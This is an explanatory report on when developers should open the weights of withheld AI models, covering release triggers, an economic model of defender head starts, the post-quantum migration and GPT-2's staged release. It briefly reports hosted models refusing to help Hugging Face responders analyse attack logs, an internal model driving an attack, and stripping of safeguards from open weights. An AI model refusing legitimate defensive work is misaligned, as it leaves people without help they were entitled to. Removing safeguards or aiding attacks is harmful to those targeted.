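# When to open the weights of a withheld AI model: calendar delays, successor releases and evidence-based conditions

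## What is decided when weights are opened later

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Training sets their values. Inkling, a large model that the American company Thinking Machines published in July 2026, has 975 billion weights (Willison, *Inkling*, 2026). Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computing hardware can run it without its developer's help or knowledge.

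A model's weights are open when anyone can download, run and modify them, whatever the licence says about training data or code. "Open source" in the scientific and software sense is broader. As *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains, it also includes the code, data and methods. A model is withheld when its developer keeps the weights private, usually while selling access to the model.

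Some developers first offer a model as a service on their own servers and publish the weights later. The lag is the time between the two, counted here from the day the public can first use the hosted model. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners had access in the meantime. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified a delayed opening on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

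### What hosting allows, and what a download ends

In hosted deployment, the weights stay on servers the developer controls. Users send requests through a web page or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another) and receive only the answer. The developer can therefore watch for patterns of abuse, fix safeguards that people bypass, refuse requests, close accounts or take the model offline. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives much the same list in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and adds that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are released.

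In a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), OpenAI (2024) reported that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-linked groups that were using two of OpenAI's hosted models to assist cyberattacks. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the same groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the developer. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells hosted access, and the case cannot show how many abusers went unnoticed. Its basic point still holds, because a developer can cut off only people who use the model through its servers.

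A provider has almost no control over how a model is used once its weights are open, but its control over a hosted model is also only partial. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote together, concede that customers who adapt a hosted model can override its safeguards, and that a provider sees only a narrow part of what people do with its service.

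After publishing a model's weights, the developer can still monitor and patch its own service, but users no longer have to go through it. A correction reaches the copies only if the people who hold them install it. The copies include the safeguards that training built into the model, but others can alter or remove them, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls relatively easy. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions without the safeguards appeared after OpenAI published its open model gpt-oss in 2025. Ordinary adaptation for a harmless purpose can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

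Released weights cannot be recalled. A distribution site can delete the file, but people who have already downloaded it can pass it on by other means. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Halting downloads can still slow the spread, as AISI notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, and very large models are expensive to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that one of the largest open models of the time needed at least $200,000 worth of processors, not counting servers. However, people can rent such hardware, and one well-equipped group can alter a model and republish it for everyone else.

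The decision therefore runs one way. A developer can open a withheld model on any later day, and nobody can close an open one.

### Between immediate release and permanent withholding

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. A delayed opening is a planned move along that scale, and most of the steps are reversible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public.

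In July 2026, Thinking Machines published the full weights of Inkling immediately but only previewed a smaller model, Inkling-Small, whose weights were to follow after testing, as Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). At the other extreme, OpenAI and Anthropic keep lasting restrictions, requiring organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this approach with Z.ai's two-week delay.

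A developer that delays opening a model's weights may eventually open them or never do so, depending on the rule it uses to decide. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes stages that begin with hosted access for a limited group, widen to monitored public use and may eventually, but not automatically, lead to open weights.

### Four rules for opening

The simplest rule is a fixed calendar delay, under which the developer releases the weights a set time after a stated event, such as six months after the public launch. The release goes ahead regardless of who is waiting to use the weights or what has happened in the meantime.

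Under a successor trigger, the developer opens a model's weights once it has released a stronger model.

A catch-up trigger opens the weights of a withheld model once other developers' openly available models match it on stated capabilities. The rule is based on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what is already possible with existing models and tools. When equally capable models are already available, there is little reason to keep withholding the weights.

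The fourth rule, a hosted-record trigger, opens a model's weights after a stated amount of hosted use without a disqualifying incident. Some countries similarly lift restrictions on new drivers' licences after a clean period. Unlike a licence, which a court can take back, opened weights cannot be recalled.

### What a rule has to specify

Each of these is only the core of a rule. Anyone who has to apply it will need six things in writing.

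| Part | What the text must settle | Wording that leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The event from which time runs, and the version of the model | "after launch" |
| Trigger | The event or finding that permits or requires opening | "when it is safe" |
| Evidence | Which tests or records count, and how much doubt is tolerable | "after testing" |
| Decision | Who declares that the trigger has occurred | "we will release" |
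| Stop | Who may halt the release, on what grounds and for how long | "unless concerns arise" |
| Default | What happens if the day passes and nobody has decided | no wording at all |

The release of GLM-5.3 shows why it matters when a delay starts. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted partners tested the model first, wider access and the API followed, and the weights came last. If the two-week delay was counted from the announcement, the public had the hosted model for less than two weeks before the weights were released.

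Accounts also differ on what triggered Z.ai's release. Axios reported a fourteen-day period, while Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published the weights once the safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. In August the two seem to have coincided. If the tests had been unfinished on the fourteenth day, or had gone badly, only the condition would have kept the weights back. Inkling-Small had a condition but no date. Its weights would come "once that work is complete", in the words Willison quotes. They were out by the end of the month, so no harm was done, but until then outsiders had no way to tell whether they were late.

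Good behaviour in hosted use is not enough to show that a model will be safe once its weights are open, because the hosted model had filters and its users were monitored. Tse and colleagues say that a developer should test a model again when its release mode changes, and that the tests should measure the most dangerous use a well-resourced group could make of the weights after modifying them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of release decisions, adds that a release committee should know which substitutes each kind of actor already has, meaning other models or routes that give that actor an adequate version of the same capability. The committee should also know whom the release would newly enable and how much trouble the safeguards actually cause.

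Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It based this on its own evaluations, tests by four outside organisations and a study of versions of the model without refusals. The company says it has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, or how uncertainty should affect that decision.

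At present, the developer decides when to open a model's weights. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more testing, then released it after judging it no more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Petropoulos and colleagues object that, without a shared standard, the public can only take each company's word. A rule can instead have a verifier (a person or body outside the developer) determine whether the trigger for release has occurred and, if so, have the developer publish the weights. Who is responsible for harm that others do with a modified model is a separate question, which Tse and colleagues consider unsettled.

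Any power to stop a release has to be used before the weights are published. Tse and colleagues would suspend a release whenever the model crosses a "red line", their term for an unacceptable outcome, until it has been evaluated again. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists events that should each prompt a review: new foreign weights, a material fall in the cost of running models, observed removal of safeguards, and failure to deploy promised protections. A foreign open model may make further waiting pointless, while a missing protection is a reason to wait longer. It seems sensible to set a date for a new decision whenever a release is stopped, because a pause without one can become a refusal that nobody has had to defend.

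The default, which is what happens if nobody acts, is the easiest part of a release rule to forget. A committee may miss a meeting or the company may change owners before anyone decides. If the rule doesn't set a default, the weights stay private, so inaction has the same effect as deciding to withhold them. If the default is instead to publish on the set date unless somebody objects, the weights could be released through an oversight, and publication can't be reversed.

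### Permission, obligation and two ways to fail

A rule that a company "may" publish a model's weights after twelve months forbids earlier release but allows the company never to publish them. If the rule says "must" instead, the company also cannot keep withholding the weights after that time. Thinking Machines used both kinds of language in the same month. It promised weights for Inkling-Small, and for its models in general it described stages that might or might not end in open weights. These statements are consistent, but anyone planning around a future release should know which kind they are relying on.

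The choice also affects who loses when the evidence is unclear. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, a rule that permits opening only on proof of safety will never permit it, while one that requires opening unless someone proves danger will let through any dangers the tests missed. A workable rule has to lie between these, so its text should state how much doubt is acceptable.

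A developer that withholds a model's weights can fail in two ways. It can open them too early, while they still add a serious risk that more waiting would have reduced, or it can never open a model that it could safely have published. The second failure is harder to notice because there is no event to investigate. The people who go without include researchers whose work needs the weights themselves, organisations that cannot send their data to an outside server, and users who want a version that no provider can change or retire.

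Only opening too early is irreversible, which is a real reason for caution. But that reason applies to every model at all times, so on its own it would justify waiting forever. Weights can also be opened too early through a series of decisions. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can accumulate over successive releases, even when each release looked acceptable by itself.

A rule can set a minimum delay (a floor) and a maximum delay (a ceiling) that apply regardless of its other conditions. The floor guards against opening the weights too early, and the ceiling guards against never opening them. The ceiling only works if the rule requires the developer to publish the weights, because a developer that is merely allowed to publish can let the deadline pass.

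## Deciding what the delay is for and how long it must be

Developers have waited very different lengths of time before publishing model weights. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and released its largest version 264 days later. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after hosted access began. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss had their weights released on the day they were announced. Daniel Commey, who lists these dates in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, warns that five cases are too few to establish what is typical. They also can't establish how long a delay should be, because eleven days may be enough for one purpose but not for another. Whoever sets a delay therefore has to begin by saying what it is for.

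### Four purposes and the lengths they imply

A delay can give defenders time to prepare. A model that finds security flaws helps both attackers and the people who maintain software, but maintainers need longer because they must write a fix, test it and wait for users to install it. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, give the example of Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release. A delay for this purpose should last until the protection is in place, which could take weeks for a browser that updates itself and years for industrial equipment that an engineer has to visit.

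A developer may instead be waiting until release adds little risk because other open models can already do the same things. The length of the delay then depends on its competitors. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open models trailed comparable closed ones by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, but its estimate a year earlier was six to ten months. A rule with this purpose should therefore specify the event that will trigger release, not a guessed date.

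The developer can also use the delay to learn how people misuse the model and where its safeguards fail. Elapsed time is a poor measure of how much the developer has learned, because it may learn more in two weeks from ten million users than in a year from a thousand. The length of the delay should therefore depend on the amount and variety of use.

A delay can also protect revenue, because once the weights are public, any company with enough hardware can sell access to the same model. A developer with this aim will wait for as long as customers pay extra for the model, which is usually until something better replaces it. Commey points out that hosted access also protects a developer's usage data and its customers' dependence on it, and that these private benefits remain whether or not withholding gives defenders any time. A laboratory that gets these benefits, and bears none of the harm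 to excluded defenders, may therefore withhold the weights for longer than the public interest requires. A company may also open a model too early because free weights undercut a competitor's product or establish a technical standard, while the misuse harms other people.

Earning back the cost of training is a legitimate reason to wait, but a company should not give a safety reason for a lag it based on its sales forecast. An outsider can look for this by asking what would end the lag early. If every selected defender finished patching in six weeks, a lag meant for defenders could end in the seventh, while one meant for revenue would continue. A rule with several purposes needs a separate end point for each. Otherwise, the purpose that takes longest to meet will set the length of the lag without anyone having chosen it.

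### The case for not waiting

Some people, such as Ben Brooks in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), think that keeping open models behind the frontier is a mistake, however short the lag. Brooks observed that American companies were converging on an unspoken policy of opening only models weaker than their best ones. OpenAI, for example, approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than existing closed models, and launched GPT-5 two days later.

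Brooks objects partly because the evidence is uncertain. Experts disagreed widely about the gravest risks, and the 2025 International AI Safety Report found it unclear how AI affects the balance between cyberattack and defence. Brooks would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce at lower cost. He also thinks developers give too much weight to safeguards inside the model. Whichever model a criminal uses, banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can close vulnerabilities, and suppliers can control the ingredients of dangerous weapons.

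The other part is what users lose. If every open model trails the frontier, anyone who needs the best available system has to rent it from a few companies, without the control that weights give. Brooks cites 140,000 published variants of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen as a sign of how much people do with open weights. Under a constant one-year lag, users of open models are always a year behind, a loss that is easy to underestimate because each model is eventually opened.

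Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a more political version of the argument in an August 2026 essay, "The Future is for Everyone". According to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, he called it "inherently problematic" to claim that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe. He also wanted lower American barriers to open models so that US companies could compete with Chinese ones. Meta planned to publish the weights of its most advanced model, Muse Spark 1.2. Meta gains commercially from openness, as OpenAI does from hosting, so its preference is weak evidence about safety. Zuckerberg did propose a check on releases, saying that Meta's independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria.

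The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, supports part of this case. Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial hosted models refused to help, apparently because the material looked like an attack, so the team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open model that it ran itself. Withholding weights can therefore leave defenders without help when they urgently need it. Commey cautions that the incident does not show that releasing the refusing models would have prevented the intrusion. He suggests alternatives to public release, such as an emergency mode for identified responders or a vetted model on an operator's own servers.

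Brooks himself concedes that open weights may be impossible to withdraw if someone discovers a dangerous capability after release. Requiring confident evidence of harm before any restriction works well for products that a regulator can later take off the market, but with open weights the evidence may come too late to be of use. His August 2025 judgement that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages also looks dated. OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face attack and identified one of its own internal research models as the principal driver. That model was withheld and running with reduced safeguards, so the attack is weak evidence about open weights as such, but it does show what a model of that strength can do.

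The other reply concerns opportunistic misuse. If a developer withholds a model, a foreign intelligence service will probably find another, but bored teenagers and small-time fraudsters probably won't, so these opportunists gain far more from a public download. Safeguards that an expert can remove may still deter them.

Both replies justify waiting only if something useful happens in the meantime. If nobody patches anything, no test is still running and no comparable model is coming, then releasing the weights in a year will enable the same opportunists and be just as irreversible. Brooks would accept a requirement that developers obtain outside evaluations before release and document their decision, which already implies a delay until the evaluations are done. The remaining dispute is about what can justify waiting after testing has finished.

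### Whom a lag holds back

Commey sets these considerations out in an economic model. A laboratory has already trained a system that is useful for both attack and defence, and it must choose among four policies:

- controlled access, in which people use the system only through the laboratory or another gatekeeper;
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders receive the system before its weights become public;
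- immediate open weights with default safeguards;
- immediate open weights with minimal restrictions.

The choice affects three kinds of actor. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can try to get a substitute by stealing weights, training a copy on a hosted model's answers or adopting a foreign release. Opportunistic adversaries mostly lack those routes, and their number grows as access gets easier. Distributed defenders are the many independent maintainers and organisations that each protect part of the world's software. They often lack those routes too, because an organisation such as a hospital would not steal a model.

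Nobody knows in advance when a particular group will obtain a substitute, so the model treats the wait as random, with a constant rate of success, λ (lambda). The average wait is 1/λ. Commey's illustrative baseline sets λ at 0.95 a year for adversaries, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and at 0.70 a year for defenders, an average wait of about 1.43 years. With those numbers, withholding the weights delays defenders longer than it delays the adversaries it targets. Commey proves that this happens exactly when adversaries find substitutes at a faster rate than defenders.

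The same reasoning shows what each group gains from release. The chance that a group still lacks a substitute at date t is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Multiplying this by the model's usefulness to the group gives the expected capability that immediate release would add at that date. If the model is equally useful to defenders and sophisticated adversaries, release after one year at the baseline rates adds 0.50 units for defenders and 0.39 for the adversaries. Opportunists have a rate near zero, so they gain almost the full unit. The ranking of defenders and adversaries can reverse under other rates. With an adversary rate of 0.2 and a defender rate of 1.5, release after a year adds about 3.7 times as much for the adversary, because defenders would mostly have found a substitute by then.

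These gains are only part of what determines the best policy. The full model adds up the benefits of access over time, giving later years less weight, and subtracts the harm and a one-time loss because a release cannot be recalled. It assumes that harm grows more than proportionally with adversaries' lead over defenders. A lag that seems useless against spies may still be worthwhile if opportunistic misuse is harmful enough. Even if a lag does slow spies, it may not be worthwhile if it denies access to the people who would have fixed the software.

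### The chance of a real head start

A defender-first window works only if defenders have put their protection in place before two other things happen: an adversary finds a substitute, and the weights become public. Commey derives the probability of that:

**P = μ/(μ+λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))**

Here P is the probability that the head start succeeds. μ (mu) is the rate at which selected defenders turn access into working protection, so their average time is 1/μ. λ is the adversary's rate of finding a substitute, as before, and τ (tau) is the length of the window in years. The formula comes from multiplying the chance that defenders finish at each moment by the chance that the adversary still has no substitute then, and adding up the results over the window.

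The fraction μ/(μ+λ) is the chance that defenders would win the race if the window never closed. The bracketed term is the chance that either side has finished by time τ. A longer window increases only the bracketed term.

In Commey's baseline μ is 2.5 a year, so defenders need an average of about five months. With a six-month window, the head start succeeds with a probability of about 0.60 when λ is 0.95 and about 0.43 when λ is 3, which corresponds to an adversary that finds a substitute in four months on average. The formula gives these values for other windows:

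| Length of window | λ = 0.95 a year | λ = 3 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Three months | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Six months | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| One year | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 0.72 | 0.45 |

With a two-week window, the adversary's speed hardly matters because defenders have too little time to finish. Against the faster adversary, almost all the benefit comes in the first six months, and doubling the window to a year raises the probability only from 0.43 to 0.45. Keeping the six-month window but doubling the defenders' speed would raise it to about 0.61. Spending on patching and rollout may therefore improve safety more than extra months of secrecy would.

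A committee can also choose the chance of success it wants and work out how long the window must be. For an even chance, the window must last about four months against the slower adversary, but no window is long enough against the faster one. Commey gives a more extreme case, in which defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and the adversary needs three months (λ = 4). A one-year window then succeeds only 11% of the time, even though it could be announced as a year's head start for defenders. Even an unlimited window would barely improve those odds.

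The formula probably overstates how much protection a short window gives. It assumes that defenders who are still working are equally likely to finish on any day, including the first, whereas a real patch takes some minimum time to write and test. It also describes a single representative deployment. Commey acknowledges that it leaves out fixes that don't work, defenders who lag behind the rest, and recipients who leak the model. Someone applying the formula should estimate μ from records of how long comparable fixes took to reach users, and use the slowest important group instead of the average.

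### Why 1.72 years is not the answer

In Commey's full model, the window that maximises welfare at the baseline is 1.72 years. With that window, the defender-first policy scores −1.067 on the model's scale, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and minimally restricted release −1.955. Commey warns against reading the length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he imposed on the search.

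Another reason for caution is that the case for the longer delay depends partly on the discount rate. Going from one year to 1.72 years raises the chance of a head start by only about two percentage points at the baseline rates, so the extra time needs another justification. Part of it is that a longer delay postpones opportunistic misuse and the one-time loss from release. The baseline discounts the future at 0.35 a year, so a loss postponed by 1.72 years counts for only about 55% as much. The benefits of openness are discounted in the same way, but a planner who cared more about later years would value the postponement differently. Commey kept the discount rate fixed in all his sensitivity tests.

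Those tests varied thirteen other inputs, including the two substitution rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the speed of deployment. For each of 2,048 combinations, the program recorded which policy gave the highest welfare. Commey then repeated the tests with narrower and wider ranges for every input.

| Policy with the highest welfare | Reference ranges | Narrow ranges | Wide ranges |
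|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | not given here | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | not given here | not given here |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 7.7% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted weights | 6.8% | 0.5% | 10.6% |

In the wide ranges, the defender-first window accounts for the remaining 23.7%. In the narrow ranges, the defender-first window and safeguarded release together account for the remaining 91.8%, and safeguarded release has the larger share.

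The shares count points in ranges that the analyst picked, and Commey says that they have no interpretation as probabilities, so the first column does not show a 44% chance that immediate release is best. Controlled access wins four times as often in the wide ranges as in the narrow ones, although only the ranges differ. Many of the results are also close. In the reference ranges, 118 of the defender-first window's 642 wins were by less than 0.01 on the welfare scale.

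The direction of the changes is more useful than the totals. Controlled access wins at 2.5% of the points in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and at 38.2% in the highest. Its share falls from 25.3% in the quarter with the slowest adversaries to 12.9% in the quarter with the fastest. A committee therefore has some reason to wait if it expects heavy opportunistic misuse and slow substitution, and some reason not to if it expects the reverse. It can't take those expectations from the model, because nobody has yet measured how long sophisticated actors need to find a substitute or how long defenders take to turn access into working protection.

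### What software disclosure can teach

Software security has dealt with a similar question for decades. When a researcher finds a flaw, publishing it at once helps attackers, while keeping it secret lets the vendor put off the repair. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model a public-interest body that sets a protected period and a vendor that decides when to release a patch. In their model, the best period is long enough for the vendor to produce a patch but short enough to make the vendor hurry. The industry settled on about 90 days, often with another 30.

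Commey's formula omits the pressure a deadline puts on the vendor, since μ stays the same whatever the deadline. If a firm date makes defenders work faster, a shorter window could protect more people than a longer one, which is a reason to tell defenders the date in advance. This reason is weaker for volunteers and small organisations, which may have no spare staff to assign however close the date is.

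The comparison is limited because a disclosed flaw loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed the patch, while an open model can go on finding new flaws in other software. The 90-day norm also depended on attackers not already knowing the flaw, not rediscovering it before the patch was ready, and needing a good while to work out an attack from the patch itself. Landolt and colleagues think AI is eroding these conditions, and they report that the time needed to work out an attack from a patch has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

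In their own analysis, the decision belongs to the laboratory that holds the model rather than the person who holds a flaw. The laboratory commits to a release policy, and a defender and an adversary then race to patch or exploit a set of vulnerabilities. In each round, the defender can try to detect a flaw or to build, test or ship a patch. A shipped patch protects more users as they install it. The adversary can detect the flaw and build an attack, or wait for the patch and reverse-engineer it. Each side's chance of succeeding at a step depends on the model available to it.

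Landolt and colleagues find that the defender's welfare depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities. Public release gives both sides the new model, and the adversary keeps the advantage of needing fewer steps. An embargo leaves both with the old model, so it helps neither side. Only early access for defenders creates a gap, and the laboratory has to weigh that gain against what it loses by postponing the public release. The result relies on estimates from a panel of language models and assumes that the adversary stays a generation behind throughout the early-access window. Commey's λ measures how soon that assumption fails.

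So keeping the weights secret does not by itself help defenders. If the delay starts at the public hosted launch, attackers can use the service during it too, and defenders' only advantage is whatever the provider's monitoring and refusals deny to attackers. If the purpose is to give defenders a head start, the relevant time starts on the day they get usable access, which should come before the public launch.

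### A test case: replacing the world's encryption

The defence can take years, as events in late 2026 show. Most secure communication relies on public-key cryptography, mathematical methods that let strangers agree on a secret key or check a digital signature. Large quantum computers, if engineers can build them, could break the methods in common use, so governments have been moving to replacements known as post-quantum cryptography. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published research that weakened the mathematical foundations of two of these replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It made the discoveries with unreleased Claude models, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

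Nobody had broken a deployed system. Anthropic had shown the work privately to cryptographers beforehand, and an independent review group concluded that the proposed attack would need more computation than known attacks, as Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat to the cryptography in use. But they expected such AI capabilities to spread, including to criminals and hostile states, and wanted to strengthen the country's systems before that happened, according to The Paypers, a payments industry news site.

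That is the reasoning behind a defender-first window, and the deadlines for moving to quantum-resistant encryption suggest how long it would have to be. The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) requires agencies to change how their most important systems establish keys by 31 December 2030, and how they sign data by 31 December 2031. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, gives the federal deadline only as 2030. The order excludes national security systems, for which the NSA requires quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases from 1 January 2027. Google is aiming for 2029. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants large organisations to finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

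At the time of the joint statement, the two federal deadlines were a little over four and five years away, so a six-month lag would cover about an eighth of the time to the nearer one. If migration takes four years on average, μ is 0.25, and with the baseline adversary rate of 0.95, Commey's formula gives a six-month window about a 9% chance of success and an unlimited window only 21%. The four-year average is assumed from the deadlines, not measured, but even if migration were twice as fast, the six-month chance would stay below 20%.

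The work also proceeds unevenly, which an average doesn't show. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported that 73% of the human traffic reaching its network already had post-quantum encryption, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. A few months could be enough for a large provider to change its settings, but would do little for devices with cryptography built into the hardware, because owners may have to replace them. A release committee would need to know which of these systems the model threatens.

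Delaying the release of weights cannot protect everything. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten encryption*. New encryption cannot protect the copies they already hold, so a delay can at most postpone when they read them. Withholding weights also does not stop others from using a published discovery. Anthropic's models were still unreleased when its papers came out, and anyone able to follow the mathematics could build on it.

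For a capability of this kind, the developer cannot honestly justify a delay of a few months by claiming that defenders will have finished by then. It could tie release to milestones such as tested patches and a stated share of protected systems, as Commey recommends for defender-first windows. With encryption, that might mean withholding the model into the 2030s, by which time adversaries would probably have a substitute. If the developer wants to release sooner, it needs another reason, such as that comparable models are already open or that the model adds little to known attacks, and the rule should require evidence for that reason instead.

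## Fixed calendar periods

A developer can set a date for releasing the weights even if it can't predict when defenders will finish their work, and nobody has to interpret a test result first. A calendar rule fits in one sentence, but two careful readers of "six months after launch" can still arrive at dates several months apart.

### When the period starts and who can extend it

Suppose a rule sets a six-month delay without specifying when it starts, and a model finishes training on 1 March. Staff begin using it for their own work on 1 April, and selected outsiders receive a preview on 1 May. On 1 July the hosted service opens to everyone, which companies call general availability. The delay could start on any of these dates.

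| Starting event | Weights come out | Public hosted use by then | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training, 1 March | 1 September | Two months | Nothing without the developer's records |
| First internal use, 1 April | 1 October | Three months | Nothing without the developer's records |
| Limited preview, 1 May | 1 November | Four months | The date, if the invited users may talk about it |
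| General availability, 1 July | 1 January | Six months | The date |

The end of training is hard to date because training may continue after launch. Mistral was still training its Large 4 model when it opened a hosted preview in October 2026 (Stanciuc, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*, 2026). A developer can also move the start of the delay by adding a round of training or by declaring an earlier version finished. The case for counting from first internal use is stronger, since people can steal or misuse a model as soon as it is running, but only the developer's logs show that date.

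General availability is public, but the company decides when to declare it. Mistral called its October service a public preview, although any developer could pay to use it. If the period counts from general availability, a company could keep calling a finished product a preview and the period would never start. A safer rule would count from the first day any member of the public could use the model, free or paid, whatever the company called the service.

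A developer eager to release the weights will want a minimum delay to be counted from an early date, while a reluctant developer will want a maximum delay to be counted from a late one. A rule that sets both can count the minimum from public availability (or, for a defender-first window, from the defenders' first access) and the maximum from the earliest event that outsiders can date, such as the announcement.

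A fixed period doesn't constrain a developer that can extend it at will. Extensions should be based on facts that someone could confirm later, such as a safeguard that needs repair or a patch that hasn't reached users. A competitor's launch shouldn't count as a reason. Each extension needs a new date and a statement of what will be different by then. People who aren't responsible for the model's sales should decide whether to extend.

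### The staged release of GPT-2

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* calls OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. GPT-2 was a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In February OpenAI described the model but withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). It then published four versions, from the one with the fewest parameters (another word for weights) to the one with the most.

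| Release | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million |
| May 2019 | 355 million |
| August 2019 | 774 million |
| 5 November 2019 | 1,558 million |

The public had no hosted access to the largest version during the 264 days between announcement and full release, so that period is not a lag in the sense used here. The release also did not strictly follow a calendar rule. In August OpenAI planned to release the largest version "in a few months", but said that a research partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. It gave no exact date and no threshold for either condition, and it reserved the decision for itself.

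OpenAI used the time to have four institutions study the unreleased model. Cornell University examined how readily people believed its text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists could use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect text from versions of the model adapted to a particular subject.

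In Cornell's research, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped select the GPT-2 samples. OpenAI said in August that results like these made it more cautious. By November, Cornell had compared the model's sizes, and readers gave the three larger versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The difference between the two largest versions was so small that OpenAI became more inclined to release the largest.

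In August OpenAI looked at how convincing the text was, but in November it looked at how much more convincing the largest version was than one it had already published. That increase was 0.19 points, compared with 0.84 when measured from the 355-million-parameter version. The accumulated risk that Tse and colleagues warn about can build up this way in a staged release, because each new version looks like a smaller step when it is compared with the version released just before it.

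The Middlebury researchers showed that they could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Their work did not show that anyone had attempted such misuse. OpenAI found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no strong evidence of misuse, and admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

The wait did little to improve detection. In August, OpenAI thought a usable detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, while existing methods had accuracy in the low to mid 90s. In November, its own detector identified about 95% of the largest version's text, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on without human judgement and other evidence. OpenAI released the model anyway and published the detector.

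Other groups could have ended the delay at any time by publishing a model of the same size, and it lasted as long as it did partly because some chose not to. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of OpenAI's largest. Yet nobody had published a model with the full 1,558 million parameters. Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had chosen to hold back their largest models.

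Larger models became public between August and November, but OpenAI kept to its plan, saying it wanted to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release. It concluded that staged release combined with access for research partners was likely to be a key foundation of responsible publication. The evidence for that is thin because, although no visible harm followed, nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. The original reason for withholding the weights had also become much weaker by the last part of the wait, when OpenAI kept them private only to complete its plan.

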